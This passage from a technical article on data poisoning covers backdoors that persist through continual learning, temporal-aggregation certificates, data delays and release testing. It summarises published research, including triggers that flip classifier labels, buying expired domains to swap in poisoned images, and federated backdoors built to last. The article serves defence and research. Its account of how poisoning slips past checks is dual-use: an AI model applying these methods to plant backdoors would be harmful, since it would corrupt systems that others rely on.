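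The one-time attack also worked when Guo and colleagues moved it to later tasks. The ASR stayed between 81% and 99%, and each further task lowered it by less than two percentage points on average. The attack also worked on a text classifier that learned to sort online posts over ten tasks. Adding the name of the baseball player Ray Lankford to a post about hockey made the classifier label it as baseball, with an ASR of 85% after the last task.

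This attacker controls the whole training process for one task and can change the weights directly, which someone who only edits web pages can't do. The result is most relevant to companies that let a contractor run an update or that build on weights from a stranger. The experiments also used small, simple image datasets.

### A guarantee measured in months

Certificates that hold only up to a set number of poisoned examples offer little protection against an attacker who can always add more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose measuring an attack by time instead. An attack's earliness is the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. If a company collects data until the end of December and an attacker poisons photographs in April and June, the earliness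 is nine months and the duration is three, counting the first and last months.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model each month on the data from the last n months. The k newest models then vote on each input. Poison that began in the last τ months can reach only the newest τ models, so it can't change the answer if

a − b ≥ τ

where a and b are the votes for the leading class and its rival among the other k − τ models. (If the rival wins ties, the difference has to be at least τ + 1.)

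Suppose the traffic-sign company has twelve monthly models, each trained on one month of photographs. For a certain picture, the models from January to October vote "stop" and those from November and December vote "speed limit". If "stop" wins ties, the guarantee works as follows:

- **Earliness:** Poison that began in July can reach six models. The six older ones all vote "stop", so the worst result is a 6–6 tie, which "stop" wins. If the poison began in June, "stop" could lose 5–7. The answer is therefore safe against an earliness of up to six months.
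- **Duration:** Poison that lasted from March to June could turn four "stop" votes into "speed limit", which again gives a 6–6 tie. A fifth month could turn the result to 5–7. The answer is safe against a duration of up to four months.

Within these limits, the guarantee holds for any number of poisoned photographs, even if every photograph from March to June is poisoned. With the same 10–2 vote, a partitioned ensemble that splits its data by hash could certify the answer against only four inserted photographs. However, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who gets around the time limit by adding a few photographs every month for seven months, however small the total.

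Using more months of data per model weakens the guarantee for duration, because poison that lasts τ months can reach τ + n − 1 models when each model uses n months of data. If each of the company's models used three months of data, the four models in the example would correspond to only two months of poisoning.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models sorted into 41 categories. With 24 models, each trained on a single month, they could guarantee that poison would not change a sizable share of the predictions if it began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or if it lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these limits from the votes and did not carry out an attack.

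Adding older models to the vote lowered accuracy slightly because the news had changed since they were trained. The drop was small partly because accuracy was modest to begin with. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.1% of the time. Training a single model on twelve months of data instead of one raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel headlines but lowered it from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news.

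Training takes hardly more computation than ordinary monthly retraining, because the company trains one new model each month and reuses the old ones. Answering an input requires running all 24 models. As in the faster version of SafeNet, the models share a pre-trained model, which saves most of the computation, but the guarantee doesn't cover any backdoor in the shared part.

The guarantee also requires each model to learn only from its own months. If the company made each version by fine-tuning the previous one, poison from January could still affect the December model. The company also has to date each image by when it downloaded the content rather than when the address joined the dataset's list, because an attacker who buys an expired domain can put a new image at an address that has been on the list for years.

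### Delaying new data, keeping old versions and testing releases

A short delay before using new data can remove much of the poison if someone checks the source. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors revert 50% of malicious Wikipedia edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. They suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. This would leave a fifth as many malicious edits, though attackers could turn to articles that few people watch. For most of the web, nobody reviews changes, and the new owner of an expired domain can wait until the delay ends.

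Old versions of a model are useful even to a company that doesn't combine them in an ensemble. If the company discovers that poisoning began in June and still has the May version, it can return to that version while it trains a replacement. If it has also kept each month's data separate, it can leave the suspect months out when it retrains.

Testing a new version's accuracy before release will catch a failed update or crude sabotage, but it would have missed the backdoors in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments. In federated learning, the server could also run some rounds with only trusted participants before each release, to let recent backdoors fade. In Zhang, Panda and colleagues' Reddit test, 20 clean rounds would have brought the ordinary backdoor's ASR below 50%, but the backdoor designed to last would have needed more than three times as many.
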